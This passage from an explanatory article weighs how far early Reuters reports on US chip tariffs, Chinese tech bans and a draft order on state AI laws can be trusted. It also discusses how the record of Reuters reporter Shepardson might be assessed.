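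In December the US Trade Representative decided not to impose additional tariffs on Chinese chips until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025). The decision fits the sources' claim that officials wanted to avoid provoking China, but it only partly settles the matter because it came from a separate inquiry into Chinese chips. The tariffs in the Reuters story would have applied to chips from many countries.

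A report that an administration is "considering" a ban is also hard to prove wrong, because it is accurate even if the ban is later abandoned and looks prescient if the ban is adopted. In February 2026, a Reuters story published by The Standard as *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* cited four people who said the Trump administration had shelved restrictions on Chinese equipment for data centres before a meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping. By August, officials were reportedly drafting a ban on some of that equipment. Perhaps the policy changed twice, or perhaps different officials wanted different things.

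Scoops let readers learn of a policy while it can still change. Opponents of the order on state AI laws had three weeks between Godoy's report and the signing to object to specific provisions. State officials had complained that an earlier attempt in Congress would stop them from protecting children, and in the signed order Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. The leak may have had nothing to do with that instruction. But if Reuters had waited for the White House to release the order, opponents would have seen the text only when it took effect.

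This is a good reason to publish, though it applies better to some reports than others. Companies with lobbyists in Washington and traders who subscribe to Reuters can usually act on an early report more easily than the public can. Godoy quoted from the draft, so readers could compare it with the final order. A report based only on what people said about a plan gives readers less to check, so they need to know how many people spoke, how close they were to the decision and whether it was final. Chen, Hunnicutt and Dastin included most of these details and repeated their sources' warning that the government could still impose the tariffs at any time.

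### What others have said about him

There appears to be no independent assessment of Shepardson's record. The warmest praise comes from his new employer's hiring memo, and he won the awards it mentions jointly with colleagues. Rival outlets have credited particular stories, as IEEE Spectrum did with the Google letter, but those credits don't show how often he is first or right.

There is no known official denial or correction of the Google or Fiat Chrysler reports. That is mildly reassuring, especially as both relied on documents, but a correction could have been missed because other outlets don't always update their copies when Reuters corrects a story. A proper assessment would compare every exclusive he has published over a year or two, including those that came to nothing, with what the agency or company eventually did.
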